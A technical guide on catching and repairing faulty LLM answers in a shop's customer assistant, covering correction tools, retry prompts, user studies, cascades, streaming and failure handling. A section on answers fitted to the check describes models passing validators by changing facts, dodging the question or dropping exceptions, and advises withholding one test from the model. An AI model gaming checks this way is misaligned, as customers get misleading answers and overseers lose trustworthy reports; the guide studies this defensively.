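Some vendors sell repair as a feature. Microsoft announced a preview of its correction feature in September 2024 in katelynrothney's blog post *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (2024), and its documentation still labelled the feature a preview in May 2026. In one of Microsoft's examples, a medical summary calls the patient Kevin, but the name in the source is Jane, so the service changes it to Jane. If the search step had fetched the wrong patient's file, the same correction would replace the right name with a wrong one. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*, Microsoft stresses that the feature brings answers closer to the source documents but does not guarantee accurate answers.

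Vectara's *Hallucination correction* describes a similar tool, which returns a corrected summary with as few changes as possible and a list of what it changed and why. For quality control, staff can review a sample of these lists and count how often the tool changed a correct statement. But making the fewest possible changes is a questionable goal, as the change from 60 to 30 in the jacket message showed. The shop should include such cases when it tests a correction tool.

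If the tool finds no support for any of the text, it returns an empty string. Vectara's *Corrects hallucinations in generated text based on source documents* explains that this is a valid result and means the developer should remove the whole text. Passing the result straight to the customer would show a blank message, so the program should treat an empty string as a withheld answer.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Vectara automatically puts the corrected text into its own summaries, but the tool can also show the original with the doubtful passages flagged and offer the correction as an option. Offering a choice suits employees who can check the source, but a customer asking about a jacket has no good way to choose between the two versions.

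Guardrails AI's provenance validators, described earlier, repair answers by deleting unsupported sentences. In *Reducing Hallucinations with Provenance Guardrails*, Mohiuddin (2023) demonstrates this on three sentences of advice about cats, two of which recommend sweets. The repair leaves only "Cats can be retrained to use a litter box", without any instructions for doing so. Mohiuddin concedes that this answer is not very useful.

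### What users make of refusals and shorter answers

People dislike refusals, even when the alternative is a wrong answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer*", had 599 people each rate 18 responses from an AI system. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less with invented ones and least with refusals, although they recognised that the invented answers were less accurate. Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. Refusals also did not lead participants to rate the system's other answers as more accurate. *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024) likewise found that users tended to prefer a confident false answer to an admission of not knowing.

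These findings support reducing false alarms, since every good answer the shop withholds is another refusal. They give little reason to let wrong answers through, because participants in the 2026 experiment only rated answers to general-knowledge questions and lost nothing if an answer was wrong. A customer who posts a jacket back because of a wrong answer and gets no refund would probably be less forgiving.

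Users may accept a partial answer more readily than a flat refusal. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of declining potentially harmful requests with 480 participants. Replies that gave general information but no actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Those replies were deliberately vague and didn't disclose that anything had been left out, which would be a poor model for the shop. But the shop can offer something useful and still say what it couldn't confirm: "I couldn't confirm an answer for your jacket. Our policy says that sale items cannot be returned. Would you like to ask a member of staff?"

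The best evidence for shortening answers comes from Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*. They gave 148 IBM employees AI-written biographies in which, on average, 43% of the facts were wrong. Depending on the group, the false parts stayed unmarked, had a coloured highlight, gave way to the mark "[..]" or became vaguer. A fifth group saw highlights on the correct parts instead. Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was true:

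| Treatment of false parts | Right judgements | Trust in the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 78% | 3.22 |
| Highlighted | 66% | 3.23 |
| Removed | 86% | 3.87 |
| Made vague | 90% | 3.87 |

Removing the false parts or making them vague led to significantly more correct judgements than highlighting them, but not significantly more than leaving the text unmarked. Participants did not rate the shortened answers as significantly less complete, but they knew almost nothing about the people in the biographies, so they could hardly notice what was missing.

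The experiment also treated human annotators' labels as perfect, so the system never removed a fact labeled correct. With a verifier like the one in the Leiden study, about three in five deletions would remove claims that human annotators had labeled correct. Readers might trust the shortened answer more even though it had lost correct information.

### Warning labels

The shop could also deliver the flagged answer with a warning. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) showed 208 IBM employees several ways of marking an answer. Participants liked best the design that coloured every phrase according to how well the source supported it, ahead of marking only the doubtful phrases or marking nothing. But they had the source text in front of them, and the experiments measured their opinions, not whether they made better decisions.

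Studies of decisions are less encouraging. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in answers about research papers. Its 26 participants trusted the model less than with an ordinary interface, but the study found no significant change in how much they relied on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a trial with 400 people in which disclaimers and highlighting of uncertain words reduced overreliance in some cases. These warnings generally didn't help people distinguish good advice from bad, and some participants became more confident after poor decisions. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a preregistered study of 2,610 people, found that warning banners about a chatbot that flatters its users changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

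People also disagree about what a score on a label means. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some people took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was correct or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked its answer. In the team's experiment with 5,151 people, labels showing confidence or sources had small effects on how people saw the chatbot, and these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

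Labelling a wrong answer about money is therefore a poor substitute for stopping it. If the shop uses labels anyway, its residual failure rate should include every bad answer it delivers with a warning.

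## Asking the model again after a failed check

Deleting, replacing and labelling all work on the flagged answer. Re-asking discards that answer and pays for a new one. The shop's loop could look like this:

```python
def answer(question, source, max_calls=2):
    feedback, seen = None, set()
    for _ in range(max_calls):
        draft = generate(question, source, feedback)
        faults = run_all_checks(draft, source)
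        if not faults:
            return draft
        if draft in seen:
            break
        seen.add(draft)
        feedback = compose(faults, question, source)
    return hand_over(question, faults)
```

The program runs every check on each new draft, even those the last draft passed, because the model may break one field while repairing another. It also collects all the faults before it calls the model again, since one fault can hide another, as the code fences hid the length errors. The loop stops when a draft passes, when the model repeats an earlier draft or when it has used up its calls. In the last two cases, `hand_over` passes the question to staff or sends a fixed reply.

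Some evidence supports giving up on a model that repeats itself. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models up to eight chances to revise a text. Among length tasks still unsolved after four revisions, the more a model had repeated itself, the less likely it was to succeed later. The repetition may not have caused the failures, but it still helps predict when further calls will fail.

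### A poor retry message and a better one

Suppose the reply about the sale jacket has failed. A careless program might send this:

```text
Your response was invalid:
{"item": "jacket", "on_sale": true, "returnable": true,
 "return_window_days": 60, "message": "You can return your sale
 jacket within 60 days. Questions? Write to dana.r@example.com."}
Error: Sale items are not returnable.
Fix the error and do not repeat it.
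```

This message puts Dana's address back into the prompt, where the model can copy it. It describes only one of the faults. It also leaves the model two ways to remove the contradiction, one of which is to change `on_sale` to false.

A better message would be:

```text
Write a new reply to this question from a customer:
"Can I return the jacket I bought in the sale?"

An earlier draft failed three checks. First, `returnable` was true, but the shop's records list the jacket as a sale item, and the policy is "Sale items cannot be returned." The required values are `on_sale` true, `returnable` false and `return_window_days` null. Second, `message` promised a return, which contradicts the policy. Third, `message` contained an email address that is not the shop's. It may contain only help@shop.example or no address.

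The message must answer the question and agree with the fields.
If the policy does not settle the question, say so.
```

For each fault, the message lists where it is, what was wrong and what would be acceptable. It repeats the question so that the model still has to answer it, and it leaves out the failed draft. But when only one value is acceptable, as with `returnable` here, the program can fill it in and call the model again only for the wording.

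Oliveira (2026), in *Less Is More*, describes retries in a word-guessing game that runs small models on a phone. The model had to invent words of a given length and often got the length wrong. The retry message gave the reason for the rejection, restated the rule and asked for a different word. This improved compliance more than repeating the prompt did, but the model often returned the same word until the program listed the rejected words as excluded. After several rewrites of the prompt, about 10–15% of the words still broke the rules, so Oliveira took the words from a fixed list and had the model write only the hints. If the model fails at those too, the game shows template hints. These are one developer's observations from five days of work, without a controlled comparison.

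Handschuh and colleagues report a small test in which telling a model how to fix a draft that had failed a check raised successful first repairs from 5 of 10 to 10 of 10.

### Fifty text games

In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) measured which parts of a retry message help. They generated 50 small text adventures, each with three rooms, four objects and a two-step quest. A model had to write a plan of up to four commands, and a program ran the plan from the start of the game. If the plan failed, the model received feedback and tried again, with at most four calls per game. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder (14 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

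In one game, a model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The first kind of feedback was the raw error, "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state", which numbers commands from 0. A second kind gave the location of the fault and the rejected command. A third also listed, in prose, up to 12 commands that the game would have accepted at that point, and a fourth gave the same information as named JSON fields. With the fourth kind, the model replaced "open chest" with a permitted command, corrected the next command and won.

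The table shows how many of the 50 games each model won, first without any feedback and then after all its calls:

| Feedback | Qwen, first call | Qwen, all calls | Llama, first call | Llama, all calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 8 | 14 (28%) | 6 | 8 (16%) |
| Location and rejected command | 11 | 18 (36%) | 8 | 9 (18%) |
| The same plus alternatives, in prose | 9 | 35 (70%) | 6 | 29 (58%) |
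| The same plus alternatives, in JSON | 9 | 36 (72%) | 7 | 29 (58%) |

Naming the location barely helped. Qwen won seven games after a retry and Llama won one, compared with six and two with the raw error. The valid alternatives accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The format hardly mattered, although the models needed somewhat fewer calls with JSON. With 50 games, the size of the gain is uncertain. The 95% interval for the improvement from raw errors to JSON is 28 to 60 percentage points for Qwen and 28 to 56 for Llama.

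On a subset of 15 games, extra calls did not help when the models received raw errors. Qwen won four games and Llama won two, whether they had four calls or eight. When the models received the alternatives, going from four calls to eight raised Qwen's wins from 11 to 12 and Llama's from 9 to 11.

Ray and Goyal also tried 15 programming tasks, with one visible test per task and the full set of tests hidden. Qwen's first program for each task passed the visible test, so the loop never triggered a repair. One of the 15 programs failed the hidden tests, but the visible test had missed the error, so Qwen received no feedback that could have helped fix it.

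The gain from listing alternatives probably carries over best to fields with few permitted values, such as `returnable`. A list of 12 permitted commands reveals much of the solution to a two-step quest. A grounding check has no such list for a sentence about returns, so it can only supply the passage that contradicts the sentence.

### When a silent retry works better

A program can also retry silently, sending the original prompt again without mentioning the failure. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, used this in puzzles where models had a limited number of queries. If a model made an invalid query, such as asking about a part of a tree it could not reach yet, the program retried silently up to 20 times in a run before sending an error message and allowing up to five more attempts. In describing their set-up, the researchers say, without giving figures,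 that silent retries were more effective because models that saw their error often repeated the same query.

Ray and Goyal compared different kinds of feedback and never tested a silent retry, so this doesn't contradict their results. All their retry prompts contained the rejected plan. In the tree puzzle, the program also listed newly available nodes as the game went on, so the models already had most of the alternatives that helped in the text games.

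Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, compared silent retries with feedback directly, on 378 short programming tasks. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder had up to eight retries for each failed program. These are the shares of tasks they solved:

| Retry prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Original prompt only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
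| Plus the failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Plus the failed program and the test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The smallest model seems to do 12 points better with feedback than with no retry, but 6 points worse than with a silent retry. Including the test results gave no measurable improvement over the bare failure notice at any model size. When the models saw their failed program, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% when they did not. At 7 billion parameters, the differences between the prompts were no longer significant. The study links the drop from feedback to the quality of first attempts, since staying close to a fairly good program does less harm.

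The paper also concludes that retrying more than about twice is a poor use of calls. But the first two retries produced only about half of the total gain, so a team with cheap calls and a reliable test might reasonably continue.

The evidence on format errors has a gap because every retry in Verma's schema study, described earlier, included the validation error. We can't tell how many of the 451 successful Haiku steps needed that message and how many needed only another attempt.

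A model can become more likely to repeat a failed attempt after seeing it in the transcript. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied six very small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, that call other programs. When choosing among four candidate calls, the models had an average probability of 0.06 of writing the wrong one before they had tried it, and 0.54 after the transcript showed the call and its error message. Most of this increase came from the presence of the call's text, and rewording the error message changed little.

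Gumaan then let one model with 0.5 billion parameters work through 24 tasks and counted how many of its failed calls repeated an earlier failed call:

| What the program did after a failure | Repeated calls |
|---|---|
| Kept the failed call and its error in the prompt | 31% |
| Added an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% |
| Described the failure without quoting the call | 16% |
| Kept the call but blocked its exact text during generation | 8% |
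| Deleted the failed attempt | 80% |

With so few tasks, only the last two rows differ clearly from the first. Deleting the attempt did worst because the model always chose the most likely next token, so the same prompt produced the same call. A silent retry therefore needs some randomness in the model's settings. Less repetition did not mean more success. The instruction raised the share of tasks solved from 42% to 58% without clearly reducing repetition, while neither describing the failure nor blocking the text raised it.

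### Rules that belong in the first prompt

A retry message can also help for a reason that has little to do with the failure. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model write programs for a simulated robot arm and allowed five retries for each of 252 failed programs. A separate program sorted each failure into one of 14 types and added a short instruction for that type, such as "grasp the object before lifting it". The model recovered from 85.3% of the failures with these instructions and 68.3% with silent retries.

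Instructions meant for a different type of failure worked just as well, at 86.1%, and so did one fixed instruction per task. The model apparently benefited from general advice about the task and didn't need a diagnosis of the failure. When the researchers gave the fixed advice from the start, in a slightly different prompt, success on the first attempt rose from 19.3% to 36.9%.

Advice that was wrong for the task made the model recover less often. The instructions told the robot to grasp objects at the centre, but one task required holding a nut by its rim. On that task, the model recovered from 82.5% of failures with the instructions and 97.5% without them. A shop would make the same mistake if it told the model "returns are within 30 days" after every failed check, when sale items had a different return rule.

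If the shop's retry messages keep repeating the rule about sale items, the shop should move that rule to the standing instructions. This saves the second call and also helps with bad answers that the check would have missed.

### How far the results carry over to stronger models

Most of these experiments used small models, and a shop would probably use a much stronger one. Jiang and colleagues included both. Their tasks were to write texts with an exact number of words, with certain words in certain places, or with limits on each sentence. After each attempt, a program listed every remaining fault correctly, for instance how many words the model had to add or cut. These are the average shares of tasks that some of the models completed within eight revisions:

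| Model | Completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.4% |

The two best models nearly always succeeded, so small models' difficulties with feedback may not apply to them. Size alone is a poor guide to success, though, since Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better than the 70B version and far better than Qwen3 32B. It also beat three other small models by 42 to 77 percentage points when given the same drafts to start from, so its lead didn't come from better first attempts.

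In 79–90% of the failed runs, depending on the type of task, the model repeated an earlier draft. For some of these runs, Jiang and colleagues removed the earlier drafts and feedback from the prompt, leaving only the current draft and its faults. Llama 3.1 8B then wrote something new on its next attempt 42 percentage points more often, but its final success rate rose by only 11 points, to 21.7%. On other tasks and models, removing the history sometimes increased repetition. The shop should test both kinds of prompt on its own model before choosing one.

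### Models that review their own answers

A simpler approach is to omit the validators and ask the model to look for its own mistakes. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that models often failed to improve their reasoning this way. According to Handschuh and colleagues, accuracy fell without an outside signal, and earlier reports of gains had relied on the correct answers to decide when to stop. However, they cite a planning study by Kambhampati and colleagues in which feedback from a reliable outside check raised the share of workable plans from about 12% to 82%.

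Newer models are better at correcting themselves on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to reconsider their answers without outside information. The largest gains came on logic puzzles in which a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large went from 35% to 65% correct, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. At most 2.1% of the answers changed from right to wrong.

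In other tests, the gains were smaller and the review introduced more errors. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Haiku corrected 12.75% of its answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong. The study compares the review only with a single first answer, so some of the gains may come from having a second attempt rather than from the review itself. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that small models' accuracy during self-correction can fall as their reasoning gets longer.

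The shop's policy is short and explicit, which should make self-review easier, but most of the assistant's answers are already right, and reviewing them all risks spoiling some. If a review of 1,000 answers fixed 30 of the 50 bad ones and spoiled 3% of the 950 good ones, it would add about as many errors as it removed. Asking for a revision only after a failed check puts far fewer good answers at risk.

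### What retries do to the 1,000 answers

The checks in the text games and word-count tasks were exact, but the shop's grounding check makes mistakes, so each retry is another chance for a bad answer to pass. In the earlier example, blocking all 135 flagged answers (40 bad and 95 good) left 865 to deliver, 10 of them bad.

Now suppose the shop asks the model once more for each flagged answer, and each new answer has the same 5% chance of being bad, whatever the question:

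1. The model writes 135 new answers. On average, 6.75 are bad and 128.25 are good.
2. The check misses 20% of the bad ones, so 1.35 get through.
3. It passes 90% of the good ones, which is 115.4.
4. Together with the first round, the shop delivers 981.8 answers, of which 11.4 are bad.

Retrying delivers 117 more answers and takes 135 more calls. The share of bad answers stays at 1.2%, because the new answers are as good as the old ones and go through the same check.

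Real failures are seldom spread so evenly. Suppose instead that all the bad answers come from 100 hard questions, which the model gets wrong half the time, and that it always gets the other 900 right. The first round looks the same, with 50 bad answers and 135 flags. But the flagged questions now include 45 hard ones, 40 with a bad answer and 5 with a good one:

1. The model answers the 45 hard questions again and gets 22.5 of them wrong. The check misses 4.5 of these.
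2. It passes 20.25 of the 22.5 good answers to hard questions.
3. The other 90 flags were false alarms on easy questions. The model answers these correctly again, and the check passes 81.
4. The shop delivers 970.8 answers in total, of which 14.5 are bad.

If the program keeps trying until an answer passes the check, every customer eventually gets an answer. On each attempt at a hard question, the model has a 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 chance of giving a bad answer that passes and a 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 chance of giving a good answer that passes. So 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.45), or about 18%, of the hard questions end with a bad answer.

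| | Model calls | Answers delivered | Gain over blocking | Bad answers | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block flagged answers | 1,000 | 865 | | 10 | 1.2% |
| One retry, errors spread evenly | 1,135 | 982 | 117 | 11.4 | 1.2% |
| One retry, 100 hard questions | 1,135 | 971 | 106 | 14.5 | 1.5% |
| Endless retries, 100 hard questions | 1,182 | 1,000 | 135 | 18.2 | 1.8% |

The retry loop needs a limit. In the extreme case where the model always gets the same 50 questions wrong, retrying until an answer passes the check eventually delivers all 50 wrong answers, just as if there were no check.

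Good feedback improves these figures. If it cut the second-attempt failure rate on the hard questions from 50% to 10%, only 0.9 more bad answers would get through, for a total of 10.9. But no feedback can bring the total below 10, because the check passed 10 bad answers in the first round and the program never asked about them again.

The calculation assumes that the check's result for each new answer is independent of its earlier results. A check that runs on fixed rules always gives the same result for the same text. If it flags "You have a month" because the wording in the policy is "30 days", it may flag every good answer to that question, and retrying would then recover fewer answers than the table shows. The model's successive attempts are not independent either. Gumaan cites work by Yang on software repair, in which assuming independence overestimated the success rate within three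 attempts by 17.4 percentage points.

At the earlier costs of €50 per wrong promise and €2 per staff check, sending all 135 flagged answers to staff costs €270. Retrying once and sending only the remaining failures to staff costs about €104 if errors are spread evenly (€36 for staff and €68 for the extra wrong promises). With 100 hard questions, it costs about €284, slightly more than not retrying. To find out which case is closer, the shop can take the questions that led to known bad answers, have the model answer each ten times, and count how often it fails. Retries are better suited to format faults, because ordinary code can check for those almost without error.

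### Answers fitted to the check

Feedback gives the model a second aim, which is to pass, and some replies achieve that without helping the customer. The shop might see any of these:

| Fault in the message to the model | New reply that passes | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The policy does not contain "60 days" | "Return conditions vary. Please see our policy." | The reply no longer answers the question |
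| The reply contains personal data | "Write to `<EMAIL_ADDRESS>`." | The customer has nobody to write to |
| Sale items are not returnable | `"on_sale": false`, with a 30-day return window | The model changed a fact to fit the rule |
| The message is over 300 characters | The same message without the exception for sale items | The rule is now misleading |

The earlier Guardrails AI example, in which the retry returned placeholder tags instead of an invented person and address, is a real case of the second kind. The new reply, as Guardrails AI prints it, introduces the person as "without any personal identifiable information", a condition that the user never set and the model took from the failed check. Better feedback would not have helped, because a reply that did what the user asked would contain a name and an address, which the validator detects. The developer would have to change the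 check for such requests.

Ray and Goyal's results contain a milder version of this. When Qwen received raw errors, it lost 36 games, 35 of them on a command that the game did not permit. When it received the alternatives in prose, it lost 15, only 2 of them that way. The feedback almost eliminated the fault it described, but most of the remaining losses had another cause, probably plans made of permitted commands that did not reach the goal.

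How often this happens with grounding checks is unknown. The retry experiments mostly used games, program tests and word counts, where passing the check is nearly the same as doing the task. Neither the schema study nor the Leiden study of repairs tested whether the new text still answered the question.

The shop can protect itself by keeping one test out of the feedback. A judge could check whether the new message answers the customer's question, as Amazon's relevance score does. If the message fails, the program should send the question to staff without telling the model why, since a model that receives the verdict can fit its next reply to that test too. Staff should also count the answers that passed only on a retry separately and read a sample of them. In the even case above, the retry delivers 117 extra answers. If one in five of them avoids the question, 23 customers don't learn from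 the reply whether they can return the jacket, but the shop counts those replies as successes.

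## Running the checks in a live service

The customer who asked about the sale jacket has to wait while the checks run. The shop has a few seconds per answer on a live website, and it needs a plan for when a check is slow, stops working or loses its supplier.

### A time and cost budget for one answer

We assume that the assistant takes 2 seconds to write an answer and that the pattern checks, which are ordinary code, take 1 millisecond. *GLiNER Guard* reports times for slower checks, measured on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. A classifier with 147 million parameters took 20 milliseconds per request, and WildGuard, a language model with 7 billion parameters, took 744 milliseconds. Both look for harmful content, so their times are only rough estimates for the shop's own classifier and LLM judge. A judge that also had to read a long policy would probably take longer.

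| | In sequence | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the answer | 2,000 ms | 2,000 ms |
| The three checks | 1 + 20 + 744 = 765 ms | 744 ms |
| Total if the answer passes | 2,765 ms | 2,744 ms |
| Total with one retry | 5,530 ms | 5,488 ms |

Running the checks in parallel saves only 21 milliseconds because the judge takes nearly all the time. With a second judge, such as one that tests relevance, the checks would take 1,509 milliseconds in sequence but would still take 744 in parallel. But running the checks in sequence lets the shop skip the judge once a quicker check has failed the answer. That saves money if the shop then blocks the answer, but not if it re-asks, because the retry message should list every fault. According to NVIDIA, version 0.21.0 of NeMo Guardrails added an engine that runs several of its rails in parallel, but developers have to switch it on.

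A retry takes far longer than any check. In the earlier example, the check flagged 135 of 1,000 answers. Retrying each of these once raises the average wait only from 2.8 to 3.1 seconds, but those 135 customers wait 5.5 seconds, so the shop would miss a target of answering 95% of customers within four seconds.

These times are for one request at a time. *GLiNER Guard* also tested many requests at once. In its fastest configuration, the small classifier handled 194 requests per second, but the median wait rose from 20 to 480 milliseconds, and one request in a hundred took 900 milliseconds or more. In the slowest configuration of a rival model, 12.95% of requests failed or timed out.

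The shop, by contrast, has too little traffic to justify renting a graphics card all day. At 194 requests per second, the card would process 1,000 answers in about five seconds. But Guardrails AI's *Remote Validation Inference* says that some validator models take tens of seconds on an ordinary processor and milliseconds on a graphics card, so the shop should time each detector on the machine that will run it.

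An LLM judge also costs money. Each check by UiPath's new LLM judge is a model call that customers pay for on top of the agent's own usage, according to *September 2026* (2026), the release notes for the company's automation software. Suppose the shop pays €0.004 per answer and €0.002 per check. With 135 retries, 1,000 questions need 1,135 answers and checks, which cost 1,135 × €0.006 = €6.81, compared with €4.00 without checks or retries. That is 70% more, but the extra €2.81 is small compared with the €50 that a single wrong promise costs, so this shop should worry more about the delay.

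Caching can reduce both. Since version 0.18.0, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails has been able to store and reuse its checking models' responses. For a grounding check, the stored entry has to include the policy text as well as the answer. Otherwise, after the shop changes its return window, the check could reuse a verdict based on the old policy.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap check on every answer and an expensive one only on some. *GLiNER Guard* tested one on PolyGuard, a multilingual benchmark of harmful content. When the small classifier's confidence reached a set threshold, its verdict stood. Otherwise the text went to YuFeng-XGuard, a model with 8 billion parameters. These are the results for chatbot responses:

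| | Sent to the large model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier alone | 0% | 0.491 |
| Cascade, threshold 0.95 | 35% | 0.650 |
| Cascade, threshold 0.99 | 58% | 0.702 |
| Large model alone | 100% | 0.792 |

At the higher threshold, the cascade still closed only 70% of the gap between the two models. The rest of the gap comes from texts that the cascade never sent to the large model because the small classifier was at least 99% confident about them.

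The cascade saved little time here because the large model, YuFeng-XGuard, was already fast. It took only 51 milliseconds per request, far less than WildGuard, although it is slightly larger. The small model took 20 milliseconds, and 58% of responses went to both models, so the average would be 20 + 0.58 × 51 = 50 milliseconds, about the same as using the large model alone. If the large model were as slow as WildGuard, the cascade would average 452 milliseconds instead of 744.

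For its grounding check, the shop could use the detector from the threshold example as the first stage. At a threshold of 0.3, it caught 95% of the bad answers and flagged 20% of the good ones. Suppose the judge behind it has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and 50 of 1,000 answers are bad:

1. The detector sends 47.5 bad answers and 190 good ones to the judge. The other 2.5 bad answers go straight to customers.
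2. The judge catches 42.75 of the 47.5 and passes 4.75. It also wrongly flags 9.5 good answers.

Customers receive 7.25 bad answers, compared with 5 if the judge had read everything, but the judge reads 238 answers instead of 1,000 and raises 9.5 false alarms instead of 47.5. These figures assume that the two checks make their mistakes independently. If the judge would also have missed the 2.5 bad answers that the detector misses, customers receive 5 bad answers in total, and if the two checks never miss the same answer, they receive 7.5. False alarms would fall by less if both checks tend to flag the same good answers.

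If the detector at the first stage misses a bad answer, no later check can catch it, because the answer never reaches the judge, a retry or a member of staff. The first threshold should therefore be low, even if that sends many good answers to the judge. For risky subjects, the shop can also skip the detector and send every answer that mentions a refund, a number of days or a sale item straight to the judge.

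### Answers that appear word by word

Many assistants stream their answers, showing the text while the model is still writing it. The customer can start reading sooner, but the program can't take back what they have already read.

Checking unfinished text causes two further problems. First, a name or number can be split between two pieces. If one piece ends with "Write to dana.r@exam" and the next begins with "ple.com", the shop's email pattern matches neither. Second, a claim may be incomplete. "You can return your jacket" contradicts the policy if the jacket was in the sale, but the model may be about to add "only if you paid full price".

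Guardrails AI deals with this by letting each validator set how much text it needs. Guardrails AI's *Streaming* gives one sentence as the default. Guardrails AI (2024) explained that a personal-data check needs no more than a sentence, while a politeness check may need more to recognise sarcasm. For a four-sentence answer, checking each sentence once means reading 4 sentences, while rechecking the whole text after each new sentence means reading 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. But an LLM judge would need four calls to check each sentence separately, each with the policy in the prompt, and only one to check the finished answer.

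Guardrails AI's table of on-fail actions lists only `noop` and `exception` as supporting streaming. Excluding `reask` makes sense, since a new reply can't replace sentences that the customer has already read. But the company's documentation contradicts itself about `fix`. *Handling Fix Results for Streaming in Guardrails* describes how the library waits until every validator has enough text, then merges their corrections. If that works, all the validators have to wait for the one that needs the most text. Developers should rely on `fix` in a stream only after testing it on the version they have installed.

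NeMo Guardrails cuts the text by length instead. Without streaming, according to NVIDIA, it generates and checks the whole answer before the user sees any of it. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* sets out what changes when developers turn streaming on:

| | Guardrails AI | NeMo Guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Text per check | One sentence by default | 200 tokens by default, plus the last 50 of the previous chunk |
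| Order | Check, then display | Display, then check, unless `stream_first` is false |
| After a failure | `noop` logs it, `exception` raises an error | An error message in JSON ends the stream |

NeMo's default order is risky for the shop. The jacket message is only 87 characters long and fits into one chunk, so the customer would read Dana's address before any rail had run. NVIDIA's sample configuration for running rails in parallel combines a personal-data check with `stream_first: True`, so anyone who copies it gets the same result.

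Setting `stream_first` to false fixes most of this, but part of the split address still gets through. The second check includes 50 tokens repeated from the first chunk, so it detects the whole address and stops the stream. By then the first chunk has passed its own check, and "dana.r@exam" is on the customer's screen. To prevent that, the program has to hold back the end of each chunk until the next check has covered it.

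When an answer is streamed, chunk size determines how soon the first text appears. If a model writes 50 tokens per second and a check takes 744 milliseconds, a 600-token answer appears after 12.7 seconds without streaming. With chunks of 200 tokens and `stream_first` off, the first text appears after 4.7 seconds, and the answer needs 3 checks. Reducing the chunks to 50 tokens shortens the wait to 1.7 seconds, but it requires 12 checks and splits more claims between chunks.

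The shop would gain little from streaming. Its messages are short, and its program needs the complete JSON before it can compare the fields, so it should show a typing indicator while it waits for the whole reply. Streaming is more useful for answers of several paragraphs, where the program should check and release one sentence at a time.

### When a check cannot run

A check can crash, time out or return something the pipeline can't read. The pipeline then either delivers the answer unchecked (failing open) or withholds it (failing closed).

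In version 0.24.0 of NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA made the newer engine's streaming output rails fail closed. The engine also reports a broken check separately from a blocked answer, so the fault doesn't look like a sudden run of bad answers. NVIDIA lets developers choose whether the connection to an outside checking service from the company F5 fails open or closed.

The shop can estimate the cost of each option. If 5% of answers are bad and each bad one costs €50, delivering an unchecked answer costs €2.50 on average (0.05 × €50). Having staff read it costs €2, so failing closed is slightly cheaper. If only 1% are bad, delivering an unchecked answer costs €0.50 on average, so failing open is cheaper.

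These averages may be too optimistic about failing open. Checks tend to time out when the site is busiest, such as the first day of a sale, and many of that day's questions will concern the rule that the assistant gets wrong. Someone could also overload the check on purpose to get answers past it. Staff will be busy on the same day, though, so the shop also needs a fallback that requires neither a model nor a person:

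| Check that cannot run | What the program does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Withholds the reply | Developers |
| Personal data | Sends a fixed message with the shop's contact details | Whoever is responsible for data protection |
| Grounding | Shows the policy passage instead of the message | Head of customer service |
| Tone | Delivers the message and logs the gap | Head of customer service |

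Developers can set the timeouts, but whoever is accountable for the damage should decide whether the service fails open or closed. For personal data, the shop's average cost is the wrong measure because a leak harms Dana, who gains nothing from faster answers to other people.

Choosing a timeout also means choosing how often a check fails. A 900-millisecond timeout would have cut off about 1% of requests in *GLiNER Guard*'s load test. If an answer needs three such checks and their delays are independent, about 3% of answers will lack at least one verdict. One quick retry is reasonable. Guardrails AI describes retrying failed model calls with waits between attempts that can grow to 60 seconds, which may suit an overnight job but not a live chat.

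### What the logs keep

When a validator fails, Guardrails AI records the failure in the Guard's history, even under `noop`. The shop can use such logs to count failures and find broken checks, but a log of what the personal-data check caught can become a collection of personal data. The other customer's address may end up in the stored reply, in the retry prompt and, if the validator quotes what it found, in the error message. With `exception`, that message may also reach the developers' crash-tracking service.

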